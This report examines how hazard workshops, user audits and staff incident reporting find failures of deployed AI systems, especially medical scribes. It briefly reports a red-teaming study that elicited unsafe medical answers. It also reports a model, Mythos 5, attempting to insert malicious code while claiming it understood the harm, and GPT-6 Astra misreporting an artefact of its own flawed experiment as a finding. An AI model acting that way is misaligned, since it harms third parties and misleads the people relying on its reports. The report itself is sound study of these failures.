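Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that some participants had moved the missing causes to the remaining branches, for example by treating a fault in the starter as a battery problem. This would explain some of the effect without anyone having overlooked a cause. Misfiling would still be a problem in a hazard workshop, because a cause filed under the wrong heading may get the wrong remedy.

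A completed HAZOP table, with every guide word answered, looks exhaustive even if the team has left out a node. The manager who reads it is in the same position as the experiment's participants who saw the shortened diagram. Adding a row for "everything else" won't help much if people fill it in as they did in 1978. A better precaution is to show the diagram, without the findings, to someone who was not in the workshop and ask what it leaves out.

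### Vivid scenarios

The way a team describes a hazard also changes how likely it seems. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained one reason in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event behind it. Each description has a certain *support*, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is the support for A divided by the support for A and B together:

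P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually see more support for a description when it is broken into parts, because each part brings to mind evidence that the general description did not. In one study, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were due to natural causes. Other students estimated the same deaths in three separate categories, heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and their estimates added up to 73%.

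A workshop breaks up some hazards much more finely than others. If a team writes eight rows about the scribe's drafting step and one row about what the hospital does with the letter, the drafting step will probably seem more dangerous. It may be, but the team would probably think so even if it weren't. Fischhoff and colleagues found the same effect with the car, where a branch seemed more important when they split it in two.

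Adding detail can also mislead by making an event seem more probable. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that people gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California that causes a deadly flood than to a deadly flood somewhere in North America. The first event is a special case of the second, so it can't be more probable. The earthquake supplies a cause, which makes the flood easier to believe. A pre-mortem encourages this kind of explanation. "The locum was running late, the draft dropped the allergy, and the pharmacist was new" is more convincing than "an allergy goes missing", but each added detail makes that exact sequence less likely.

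Imagining a failure can make it seem more likely, even when nobody adds any detail, if the failure is easy to picture. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, students read about a disease said to be spreading on campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them. Imagining the hard-to-picture symptoms had the opposite effect. A team may therefore overrate the risk that an AI scribe records a heart attack that never happened, and underrate the risk that it gradually makes every note a little vaguer.

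People are also less sensitive to the odds when an outcome is frightening. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. To avoid losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18. Once someone in the workshop has described a child dying of an allergic reaction, the team may hardly distinguish between a failure that could happen every month and one that could happen once in fifty years. It might help to have people write down how often they expect a failure before anyone describes the patient it harms, though this is inferred from laboratory studies and has not been tested in workshops.

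## What deployers and users find that developer evaluations miss

A workshop that finds only a third of the hazards is still worth holding if the developer's tests would have missed that third, and people who recommend such exercises usually assume they would have. There is decent evidence that staff and users find real failures that developers' tests missed, but nearly all of it concerns people who were using a system rather than imagining how one might fail.

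### What would prove it

To prove that a deployer's staff or users find failures the developer misses, a study would need a list of the failures they found and the developer's own findings on the same system. Someone would also have to confirm that the failures missing from the developer's findings are real.

Suppose a medical practice's workshop lists 30 ways its AI scribe could fail, and the supplier's safety case already covers 22 of them. Over the next six months, the practice compares recordings with signed notes and finds that three of the other eight have occurred. The workshop has then identified three confirmed failures that the safety case missed, and the other five remain unconfirmed.

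Few researchers get access to the developer's findings. Companies publish only part of what they test, so a developer may have known about a failure that is absent from its safety report and considered it minor. Developers also update their products, so a fault that users find in June may not have existed in the version the developer tested in March. A hazard that an audit fails to confirm may still be real, because a six-month audit will probably not catch a failure that happens once in ten years.

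In the cleanest study, the developer's test team and a group of frontline staff would separately test the same version of a system, and a third party would check the problems each group reported. The study would also count the problems the developer found and the staff missed. None of the studies below did all of this, though a few come fairly close.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

The best-known example involves AI that is now several generations old. In 2018 and 2019, Google tried out software in Thailand that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. The software had matched specialists on stored photographs, flagging more than 90% of the diseased eyes and clearing more than 90% of the healthy ones. Emma Beede and colleagues then observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed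 in Clinics* (2020).

In the first six months, the nurses submitted 1,838 photographs, and the software rejected 393 (21%) because their quality was too low. Most of the clinics had no room that the nurses could darken, so many photographs came out dim. Nurses thought they could read some of the rejected photographs themselves, but the protocol required those patients to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a day off work and a long journey for someone with healthy eyes. Slow internet connections also delayed screening.

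The study comes close to meeting all three requirements, because accuracy tests already existed and the researchers could count the rejected photographs. However, Beede and most of the other researchers worked for Google, so the developer found these failures itself by watching nurses work in the clinics. The study is therefore better evidence for observing a system where it is used than for asking staff to imagine failures.

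A workshop might have predicted the problem, but only if it included both the nurses, who knew that their rooms were bright, and Google's engineers, who knew that the software would refuse dim photographs. Even then, it could not have produced the figure of 21%, and a clinic that expected to lose one photograph in fifty might have gone ahead anyway.

### Users as auditors

In September 2020, Twitter users posted test images in which the software that cropped photographs for previews often seemed to keep a white face and cut out a Black one. Twitter answered that it had tested the software before release and found no evidence of racial or gender bias. Its researchers then ran a larger test, which Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). The company reported that the software departed from equal treatment by 4% in favor of white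 people over Black people and by 8% in favor of women over men. Twitter stopped cropping most photographs automatically.

In this case, users complained, the developer stated what it had found, and it later ran a larger test. The users were right that the software was biased, although the most widely shared examples made the bias look much bigger than 4%. Some had also complained that the software cropped pictures of women to show their bodies, but the researchers found no evidence of that. Without the larger test, both complaints would have looked equally well founded.

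Hong Shen and colleagues (2021) named this kind of work *everyday algorithm auditing*, where auditing means probing a system for harmful behavior. They argued that ordinary users can do it well without knowing how the algorithm works, because they run into situations that no professional auditor would think to set up.

Michelle Lam and colleagues tested a more organized version in *End-User Audits* (2022). They asked 17 people without technical training to audit a widely used model that scores online comments for toxicity. Each person rated a small number of comments. The researchers' software then predicted that person's ratings of thousands more and showed where the model's scores differed. The participants found problems that experts had already reported, along with some that had received little attention. For example, the model failed to flag veiled insults that reinforce a stigma, and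 it flagged slurs that the targeted groups now use among themselves.

That overlap with the experts suggests that the users' complaints were not random. But Lam and colleagues compared the users' findings with earlier outside audits, not with the developer's own tests. The findings are also harder to confirm than those from the Thai clinics, where a photograph was either graded or not. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and many of the disagreements in the audit were based on predicted ratings that the participant never gave.

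A report of a failure is also of little use if the developer can't act on it. In *WeAudit* (2025), Wesley Deng and colleagues built a tool that leads users through an audit of generative AI, lets them compare findings and helps them write up the result. They tested it with users for three weeks and showed the reports to people who build such systems in industry, who thought the tool helped users describe harms in a form developers could act on. This is some evidence of the reports' quality, but it doesn't show how many of the harms were new to a developer. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote both *WeAudit* and the study by Shen and colleagues, so more work from people with no stake in the idea would be useful.

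Many chatbots now adapt to each user's history, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. An auditor who sends prompts from a new account is testing a version of the product that regular users no longer have. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) therefore argues that audits should follow real interactions over time. A user might at first enjoy food suggestions that fit their culture, but months later feel that the chatbot is stereotyping them.

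Cha's paper makes an argument but presents no new data. Its scope is narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only harms that users can recognize and report being upset by. A patient who doesn't know that their penicillin allergy is missing from a note, for example, won't be upset about it. Cha also points out that auditing is work, and that the people who do it may not benefit. That seems relevant to a medical practice that asks its receptionists to log a supplier's errors without extra pay.

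### Clinicians and patients with chatbots

Doctors can also deliberately try to make a system fail. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine* (2025), Crystal Chang and colleagues brought together 80 people, including clinicians, students and engineers, to elicit bad answers from OpenAI's models using realistic clinical cases. The group wrote 376 prompts. Reviewers with medical training judged 1,504 answers from four versions of the model and found 20.1% inappropriate because they were unsafe, false, biased or revealed private information.

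Unlike in many user audits, reviewers confirmed the failures. But the participants were trying to cause failures, so the 20.1% can't be read as a failure rate, and the models are long out of date. The researchers also didn't have OpenAI's internal test results, so the company may already have known about some of these failures. The finding about updates is more durable. Of the oldest model's appropriate answers, 21.5% became inappropriate in newer versions, so a deployer that tests a product once can't assume that a better model will still pass the same tests.

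All of these participants knew a good deal about medicine or software, but Andrew Bean and colleagues studied people without that background in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 adults in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use.

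When the researchers gave the same descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. The conversations showed some of the reasons. People left out important details, and sometimes a model named the right condition but the person didn't use it. Two people described much the same symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in slightly different words and got opposite advice.

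Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. The simulated patients did better than real people, and the simulated results didn't predict where real people would struggle. So a developer can't easily fix the gap in its tests by simulating users.

The experiment used models from 2024, and current ones would probably ask better follow-up questions, so the size of the gap may have changed a lot. The participants were also reading about an illness instead of having one, and the researchers tested the models alone as a stand-in for a developer's evaluation. Still, because it used random assignment, the experiment provides some of the firmest evidence that testing a model by itself can miss a failure that appears once people use it.

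Suppliers of AI scribes usually count the errors in the draft note. This experiment suggests that the practice should count the errors that remain after the doctor has checked it. That count could be much lower than the supplier's if doctors read the drafts carefully, or nearly the same if they don't.

### Trying a model on one's own work

An organization can also try the system on some of its own real tasks instead of imagining what might happen. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, did this in the fall of 2026. The staff took work they do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and wrote down what they would expect from a colleague. They then scored each model by the share of those expectations it met. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task.

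The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Some failures would have been hard to predict. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing, then reported this as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's clean house style. But Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the task set because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time.

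The next versions fell short too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. Those two have the highest scores on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. A manager who picked a model from the top of that index would still have had to find and fix its mistakes.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, offer a likely reason why developer evaluations miss what deployers and users find. They reviewed three benchmarks made from realistic office work and found that the tasks were well defined and mostly self-contained. Real work tends to arrive with missing context and unwritten standards, and someone has to notice what matters.

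The comparison has limits. Epoch's index draws on public benchmarks, and nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI knows what their internal tests showed. The judges worked for the organization whose jobs the models were attempting, which might have made them strict. A small set of hand-graded tasks can also favor one model partly by luck. Still, a deployer only needs to know which product does its own work better, and a small test of that work is probably more useful for this than a large test of other tasks. A medical practice could try two AI scribes on a dozen acted consultations, including one with a relative in the room and one in which the patient keeps changing the subject.

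### Staff who find failures and are not believed

A deployer and its frontline staff are often separate parties. In *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (2025), Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues review AI in American social work, home care and school teaching, jobs that women mostly do and that others tend to regard as low-skilled. They describe an *AI failure loop*, which starts when managers and developers misunderstand what these jobs involve, so they build a tool for the organization's targets and leave the workers out of the design. The managers and developers then evaluate the tool in ways that favor the AI, require the workers to use it, and blame them when it goes badly. The failure seems to confirm that the workers weren't very capable, which makes it easier to leave them out next time.

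The clearest case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives hotline staff in a Pennsylvania county a score from 1 to 20 for a family reported for possible child mistreatment. The developers trained it to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. But the law requires staff to judge whether the child is in immediate danger, which a score might not show even if it predicted removals perfectly. The staff noticed this mismatch, but the developers surveyed them only after finishing the model, mainly to check that they had understood the training.

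When staff sent in feedback on particular scores, they got explanations of why the scores were right. One worker described being told that "[we] just don't actually understand algorithms." The agency also expected staff not to disagree with the tool too often, and some feared for their jobs if they did. Judges have been freer to ignore the risk scores that courts give them. Doctors ignored early diagnostic software for years, and Kawakami and colleagues think this is partly why developers now consult doctors. Home health aides don't have that leverage. A nurse said of them, in an article the review cites, "When something changes they notice but are not taken seriously."

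Teachers fall between deployers and users. AI tutoring programs let each pupil move at their own pace, but teachers have to keep a class roughly together so that pupils can discuss the same material. Some teachers eventually gave up on the software. The evaluations measured what pupils learned but covered little of what teachers had to do to make the programs work.

Kawakami and colleagues chose occupations in which they had already worked with staff for years, and they were looking for the pattern they found. Their review therefore can't be used to estimate how common these loops are. But other researchers have checked the social workers' judgment against records, and it holds up rather well. For a time, a technical fault made the Allegheny tool display wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020),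 found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, compared with 9% when staff made the decisions.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that the staff decided correctly in each case, but the results make it hard to dismiss their complaints as a failure to understand algorithms. Some staff may already know about the failures a hazard workshop is meant to find, but inviting them to a meeting won't get them to speak up if management has spent two years explaining why they are wrong.

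### Imagined failures and observed ones

Most of this evidence is about people who had access to the system. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) did something closer to a pre-mortem by interviewing 25 American ambulance clinicians about the AI they expected to see in their work. The clinicians worried about privacy, legal liability, unreliable technology, software that misses the context of an emergency, losing their autonomy, and extra steps when time is short. They also feared that AI would disrupt the shared understanding of the scene that they rely on. These worries are plausible, but AI is still uncommon on ambulances, so they are forecasts, and there are no developer findings to compare them with.

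The table grades the main studies by the three requirements.

| Case | How the failures came to light | List from staff or users | Developer's findings on the same system | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening in Thailand | Google researchers watched nurses use it | Yes, through observers | Yes, accuracy tests | Yes, by counting |
| Twitter's photo cropping | Everyday use | Yes | A brief public statement | Yes for race, no for another complaint |
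| Toxicity model (Lam and colleagues) | Guided audit | Yes | No, only earlier outside audits | Partial, since it rests on users' opinions |
| ChatGPT in medicine | Red teaming | Yes | No | Yes, by reviewers |
| Medical advice (Bean and colleagues) | Randomized experiment | Observed by researchers | No, but the researchers tested the models alone | Yes |
| Epoch's tasks (Hong) | Trial on its own work | Yes | No, only public benchmarks | Yes, by Epoch's own standard |
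| Family screening tool (Kawakami and colleagues) | Everyday use | Yes | Yes, published evaluations | Yes for the wrong target, partial for single scores |
| AI on ambulances (Hou and colleagues) | Imagining | Yes | No | No |

The only row about imagined failures is also the only one without any confirmation, so the good results for users can't simply be assumed to apply to a workshop held before launch. The lack of confirmation doesn't show that imagined failures are usually wrong, because existing systems are much easier to study and hardly anyone goes back two years later to check which worries came true.

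Some of the failures in the table look easier to foresee than others. A social worker who read a one-page description of what the Allegheny tool predicted could have pointed out, before launch, that its target conflicted with the law. Nobody could have learned from a written description that the eye-screening software would reject 21% of photographs, or that people with a capable chatbot would do no better than people without one. A workshop is probably good at finding conflicts between what a system does and what a job requires, but poor at predicting how people will behave with the system.

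If so, staff should use the product before they try to imagine its failures. An afternoon of trying an AI scribe in acted consultations would give a doctor some experience to draw on. It would also make sense to repeat the workshop after a few months, since staff will have formed new habits by then.

### Skills that fade

Even frontline staff who use a system every day are badly placed to see some failures, such as the gradual loss of their own skill.

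Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed a North American hospital group for the first twelve months in which its cancer specialists used RadPlan (a pseudonym), an AI system that proposes radiation dose plans for clinicians to review and adjust. The researchers worked with 42 staff through interviews, workshops and 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud while using the system.

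The system was a success by the hospital's own measures, with planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But a planner who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. Some senior clinicians began to say their instincts felt duller, and one told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the AI, they managed it but took longer than they used to.

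The evidence is mostly self-reported. The exercise was informal and had no comparison hospital, and people who are worried about AI may be more likely to notice slow days. A colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) is a better-measured example because it tracked how often doctors found precancerous growths. It looked at four Polish centers where doctors had begun to use AI that points out polyps. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterward. The study wasn't randomized, so other changes at the centers may have contributed.

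Some of the radiation staff sensed the problem well before any measurement showed it, but they had no way to make the hospital take it seriously. An administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" The group discussions seem to have helped. After one physician asked what would happen if the AI failed and everyone had forgotten how to think, others began to describe near misses (errors that someone caught, or that by luck did no harm) that they had never connected with fading skills.

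A workshop can therefore reveal such a loss if it takes place some months after launch. A workshop before launch can only predict the loss, but the practice can then take a baseline. It could record how long its doctors need to write a good note unaided, then repeat the test a year later. A few of the radiation staff found their own remedies. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, and another ran a weekly bet, for a coffee, on what RadPlan would propose.

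### Errors that no single case reveals

Some failures show up only when somebody adds up hundreds of cases. Suppose a scribe leaves out a drug in 3% of its notes for most patients but in 6% for patients with a strong accent. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a reviewer needs about n notes from each group, where p1 and p2 are the two error rates:

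n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)^2

With rates of 3% and 6%, n is about 745. A doctor who sees two such patients each working day would need about a year and a half to see that many, and would have to check every note against the recording and keep a tally. Neither doctors nor patients will simply notice the difference. Cha mentions a study in which a GPT model recommended the film *Black Panther* more often to people whose names are common among Black Americans, but each person who gets that recommendation sees only a suggestion for a popular film.

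Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a far more serious case in 2019. Many American hospitals used a commercial program to choose patients for extra help with complicated illnesses. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that cost as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data and got the same result.

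This case meets the criteria for a failure that the developer missed about as well as any in the table, but researchers found it using a hospital's records, not through a workshop or a nurse's report. Deployers often have the evidence on their own computers, but nobody is assigned to look at it. A workshop can suggest what to look for. If a receptionist says that the scribe may struggle with some patients' accents, somebody can pull the recordings and count the errors.

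### People outside the room

Staff also tend to look for harms they can picture happening to themselves or to people they know. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), Alicia DeVos and colleagues watched people search for harmful behavior in algorithms. The kinds of prejudice people had encountered in their own lives strongly influenced where they looked and how they interpreted the results. This is why users find problems that developers don't, but it also means that a group of similar people will search the same few places.

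In the Allegheny case, the hotline staff could say a lot about how the score affected their own decisions, but the families it described were in no position to comment. Outside academics, journalists and campaigners raised the concern that the tool was biased against disabled people. An AI scribe might also affect people who don't use it, such as a daughter whose remarks about her own health end up in her mother's record, or a home-care aide who has to act on a note that describes a medication change badly.

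Cha explains why inviting a patient representative, the usual answer, may not be enough. Members of the same group can disagree about what harms them, and the few people chosen to represent them may hide that disagreement or repeat the views of the group's more powerful members. In a small practice, though, having one patient in the meeting is still much better than having none. The practice can partly make up for the views it still misses by tracing a few notes to the people who receive them and asking what went wrong the last time.

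### Misconduct by the model

Developers and specialist testers have the clearest advantage where an AI system may act against the interests of the people around it. This matters most for AI agents, which can send messages, run code or change records without waiting for approval. Frontline staff may see that an agent did something odd, but they usually can't rerun the situation a hundred times with one detail changed, which is how testers find out whether the behavior was an accident.

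During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an outside software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation. They found that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

A group of nurses could not have discovered that, and asking the model about its intentions would have misled them. But they can work out what an agent could do with the access it has. If the practice gives its scribe permission to edit the prescription list as well as the notes, the staff know better than any tester who would collect the wrong tablets and how long the error would go unnoticed. They can ask the practice to withhold that permission without first deciding whether the model would ever misuse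 it.

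## Hazard reporting by frontline staff after launch

Once an AI scribe is in use, a practice's doctors, nurses and receptionists run into its failures, including some that nobody anticipated in a workshop. If they report these failures, the practice can fix problems that would otherwise keep happening. Hospitals have collected similar reports for decades, but staff report only a small share of the events that harm patients, and the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of errors. Even so, a single good report can reveal a hazard that nobody knew about.

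### From an error to a correction

An error leads to a correction only if several things happen in turn:

1. Someone notices the error.
2. They recognize that the AI caused it, or may have.
3. They decide to file a report.
4. Someone reads the report and judges how urgent it is, a step known as triage.
5. Someone investigates the cause.
6. The practice or the supplier corrects it.
7. Someone tells the reporter what changed, which probably makes that person more willing to file the next report.

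Reporting misses some errors at every step. As an invented example, suppose an AI scribe makes 200 errors in the 2,000 notes it drafts in a month.

| Step | Share that gets through | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe makes an error. | | 200 |
| Someone notices it. | 50% | 100 |
| They attribute it to the AI. | 30% | 30 |
| They file a report. | 20% | 6 |
| Triage sends the report for investigation. | 67% | 4 |
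| The investigator finds the cause. | 50% | 2 |
| Someone corrects the cause. | 50% | 1 |

The second step is easy to forget. A doctor who corrects a draft knows that the software wrote it, but one who notices three weeks later that an allergy is missing from the note sees only a colleague's name on it and will probably blame the colleague.

The first part of the table amounts to a formula:

reports = errors × share noticed × share attributed × share filed

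The practice has only the number of reports, and it can't work out the number of errors from that because either number can rise while the other stays the same.

| What changes | Calculation | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 6 |
| A training session triples the share of errors that staff file. | 200 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 18 |
| An update doubles the errors, and doctors who now trust the drafts notice half as large a share. | 400 × 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 6 |

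A manager who watched only the reports would be alarmed by the training session but wouldn't notice the update, even though the update raises the number of unnoticed errors from 100 to 300.

Reports can also misrepresent how common each kind of error is. Suppose 160 of the 200 errors are omissions and 40 are invented statements. Suppose also that doctors notice 90% of the invented statements but only 40% of the omissions, because missing information is harder to spot. They would notice 36 invented statements and 64 omissions. If they report the same share of each kind they notice, invented statements will make up 36% of the reports but only 20% of the errors.

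To estimate an error rate, the practice has to check randomly chosen notes against their recordings. If one note in ten had an error, a check of 50 notes would find about five errors, nearly as many as staff reported from all 2,000. If it did find five, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 22%, a wide range but a better estimate than the reports could give. A random check is bad at finding rare errors. A dangerous error in one note out of 2,000 has only a 2.5% chance of being in the sample. Staff reports are more useful for errors like that, provided somebody notices them.

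### How much harm hospital staff report

In *What are incident reports telling us?* (2015), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues measured part of this chain at two Australian hospitals. Their audit of patients' records found 539 clinically important prescribing errors. Hospital staff had detected 118 of these (22%) and filed incident reports on seven (1.3%), or about one in seventeen of those they detected. The hospital with more incident reports had the lower error rate at audit, so anyone who took fewer reports as a sign of safety would have picked the wrong hospital as safer.

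Sari and colleagues (2007) found similar results at an English NHS hospital, where they reviewed the records of 1,006 admissions and compared them with the routine reporting system. The two sources together contained 324 safety incidents, and the reporting system had captured 54 of them (17%). Incidents had harmed patients in 110 admissions, and the reporting system had captured six of those (5%). But 21 of the 324 incidents appeared only in the reporting system, so staff knew about some events that the record review missed.

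In a 2012 report, the inspector general of the US health department examined whether hospital staff reported harm to patients insured by Medicare, and what the hospitals did in response. Reviewers identified 293 events in which hospital care had harmed a patient. Staff had reported 40 of them (14%), the hospitals had investigated 28, and five had led to a change in policy or practice. Staff had not considered 61% of all the events to be something they should report. Another 25% were events of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

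These figures predate AI scribes, and reporting may have improved since. Reviewers also count some harm that nobody could have prevented, such as a known side effect of a necessary drug, and a missing report matters less then. Even so, three studies in three countries found that reports captured between 1% and 17% of what record review found, either alone or combined with the reports. A practice that receives no reports about its scribe therefore has almost no evidence that the scribe is safe.

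### What aviation does differently

Aviation has a better record of getting people to report, and three features of the American system explain much of its appeal to pilots. The first is that pilots send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over the reports.

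The second feature is confidentiality. NASA's analysts may call a pilot to ask for details, then remove the pilot's name and any other identifying information before adding the report to a public database. An anonymous form would also protect the pilot, but the analysts couldn't ask follow-up questions.

The third is limited immunity. A pilot who broke a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way and formally finds that it occurred. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and the pilot must not have had a violation in the previous five years. This immunity gives pilots a personal reason to file promptly, while a doctor who reports a bad note usually gains nothing and has extra paperwork to do.

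A medical practice can copy some of this. The partners could promise not to discipline staff for errors they report within a few days, and let them report to someone other than the partner who chose the scribe. Confidentiality is harder, because in a practice with five doctors everyone can work out who saw the patient. A group of practices could solve this by sending their reports to one outside office.

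But the aviation model mainly makes staff more likely to report errors they have already noticed. Unlike pilots who narrowly miss a mountain, doctors who sign a note that omits a patient's allergy usually don't know it. In the invented example, if staff reported every error they had noticed and attributed to the scribe, the practice would receive 30 reports instead of six, and 170 errors would still go unreported.

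### AI in patient-safety and device reports

Many reporting systems make it needlessly hard to attribute errors to AI tools. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined the health system for US military veterans, where staff could use two general-purpose chatbots with patients' information and did so most often to draft notes and summarize care. The system for reporting errors and near misses had no specific way to report an AI-related event, and AI-written notes were not labeled. An investigator who suspected that a chatbot was causing a certain kind of error would have had no way to find the other notes it had written.

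The veterans' health system couldn't measure how much staff used the chatbots for clinical work either, so it had no total to compare any reports against. It had classed its ambient scribe as a high-impact use of AI, which required testing beforehand and human oversight. It had not classed the chatbots this way, though staff used them for similar documentation. After the VA Office of Inspector General sent a preliminary warning in January 2026, the health system began working with its military counterpart to add AI-related events to the reporting system they share.

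Reports on medical devices have similar gaps. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that researchers searching several regulators' databases had to screen many reports by hand, because the standard names for devices include no codes for AI. In the United States, manufacturers must report adverse events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but reporting is voluntary for doctors, nurses and patients. *General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a study of the FDA's reports on about 950 AI devices, concludes that the existing system is not enough to judge whether the devices are safe and effective.

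Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) matched the FDA's reports to the agency's list of 1,357 devices that use AI and found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025. Only 115 of these (8%) mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The others may have nothing to do with AI, or the people who filed them may not have known that AI was involved.

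Reports about the TruDi Navigation System illustrate how hard such counts are to interpret. The system shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, and its manufacturer added AI to it in 2021. In the roughly three years it was on the market before that, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. In the four years afterward, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were allegedly injured. Two patients who had strokes have sued.

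That is roughly nine times as many reports a year. The reports don't include the number of operations, so the increase may only mean that surgeons used the device more often. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and publicity could prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored. The company that now owns TruDi told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. That is a fair description of what the reports can prove, but the increase is still a reason to investigate, because a reporting system should detect a large rise in reports after a software change.

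Manufacturers often investigate reports about their own products. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed an event in only one case. It attributed some of the others to data display problems but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those 15 reports were mistaken or Medtronic was too lenient toward its own product.

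*From model failure to system harm* (2026) proposes that every report on an AI system record the product version, the input, the output, how the user responded and what happened next. Where possible, the report would also include an *exposure denominator*, the number of times people used the system. For a scribe, the practice could get that number from the supplier's monthly bill or the record system. Dividing the number of reports by the number of notes would stop the practice from mistaking heavier use for a worse product, though it would not give the error rate, because some errors go unreported.

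### Why staff stay silent

*AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* (2026) lists workload, limited feedback and a culture of blame as reasons nurses underreport incidents. *Beyond the report* (2026), a study of one maternity service, adds that staff weigh the risk to themselves before they file a report. These barriers also apply to reporting AI hazards, and AI seems to make some of them worse.

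Reporting an error is riskier for staff when the rules make them responsible for whatever the AI produces. In the veterans' health system, leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and emphasized the user's responsibility. NHS England makes clinicians responsible for the notes an AI scribe writes, so a doctor who reports an error in a signed note also admits failing to check it properly.

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. They found that employers often held workers accountable for outcomes that the AI had largely decided. Bank staff had to explain an automated system's loan refusals without knowing the reasons for them. One banker said customers are "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Two others described applicants who had gone bankrupt after a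 medical emergency or natural disaster. Both thought the system had failed to account for the cause of the bankruptcy, but they had little opportunity to add that information or change the recommendation.

In the management jobs, people had to explain a decision only when it departed from the AI's recommendation. A recruiting director said that once the AI has made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." The radiologists and other doctors were in a better position because evaluating and overruling the AI was a normal part of their work.

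Lee and colleagues did not study incident reporting, and their sample was small, so the connection to staff not reporting problems is a plausible inference. If employees have to defend every departure from the AI's advice, reporting that the advice was wrong invites an argument with whoever bought the system. This happened to the hotline staff in Allegheny County who questioned the screening tool's scores.

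People who are forced to use a system may also work around it without telling anyone. A crew member at a multinational chain told Lee and colleagues that when someone comes in to check, staff follow the scheduling system for a while, then go back to doing what they want. The manager sees either compliance or disobedience, and neither prompts anyone to ask whether the schedules are bad. Workers in these jobs also said they now talked less with managers and one another, so they had fewer chances to mention a problem informally.

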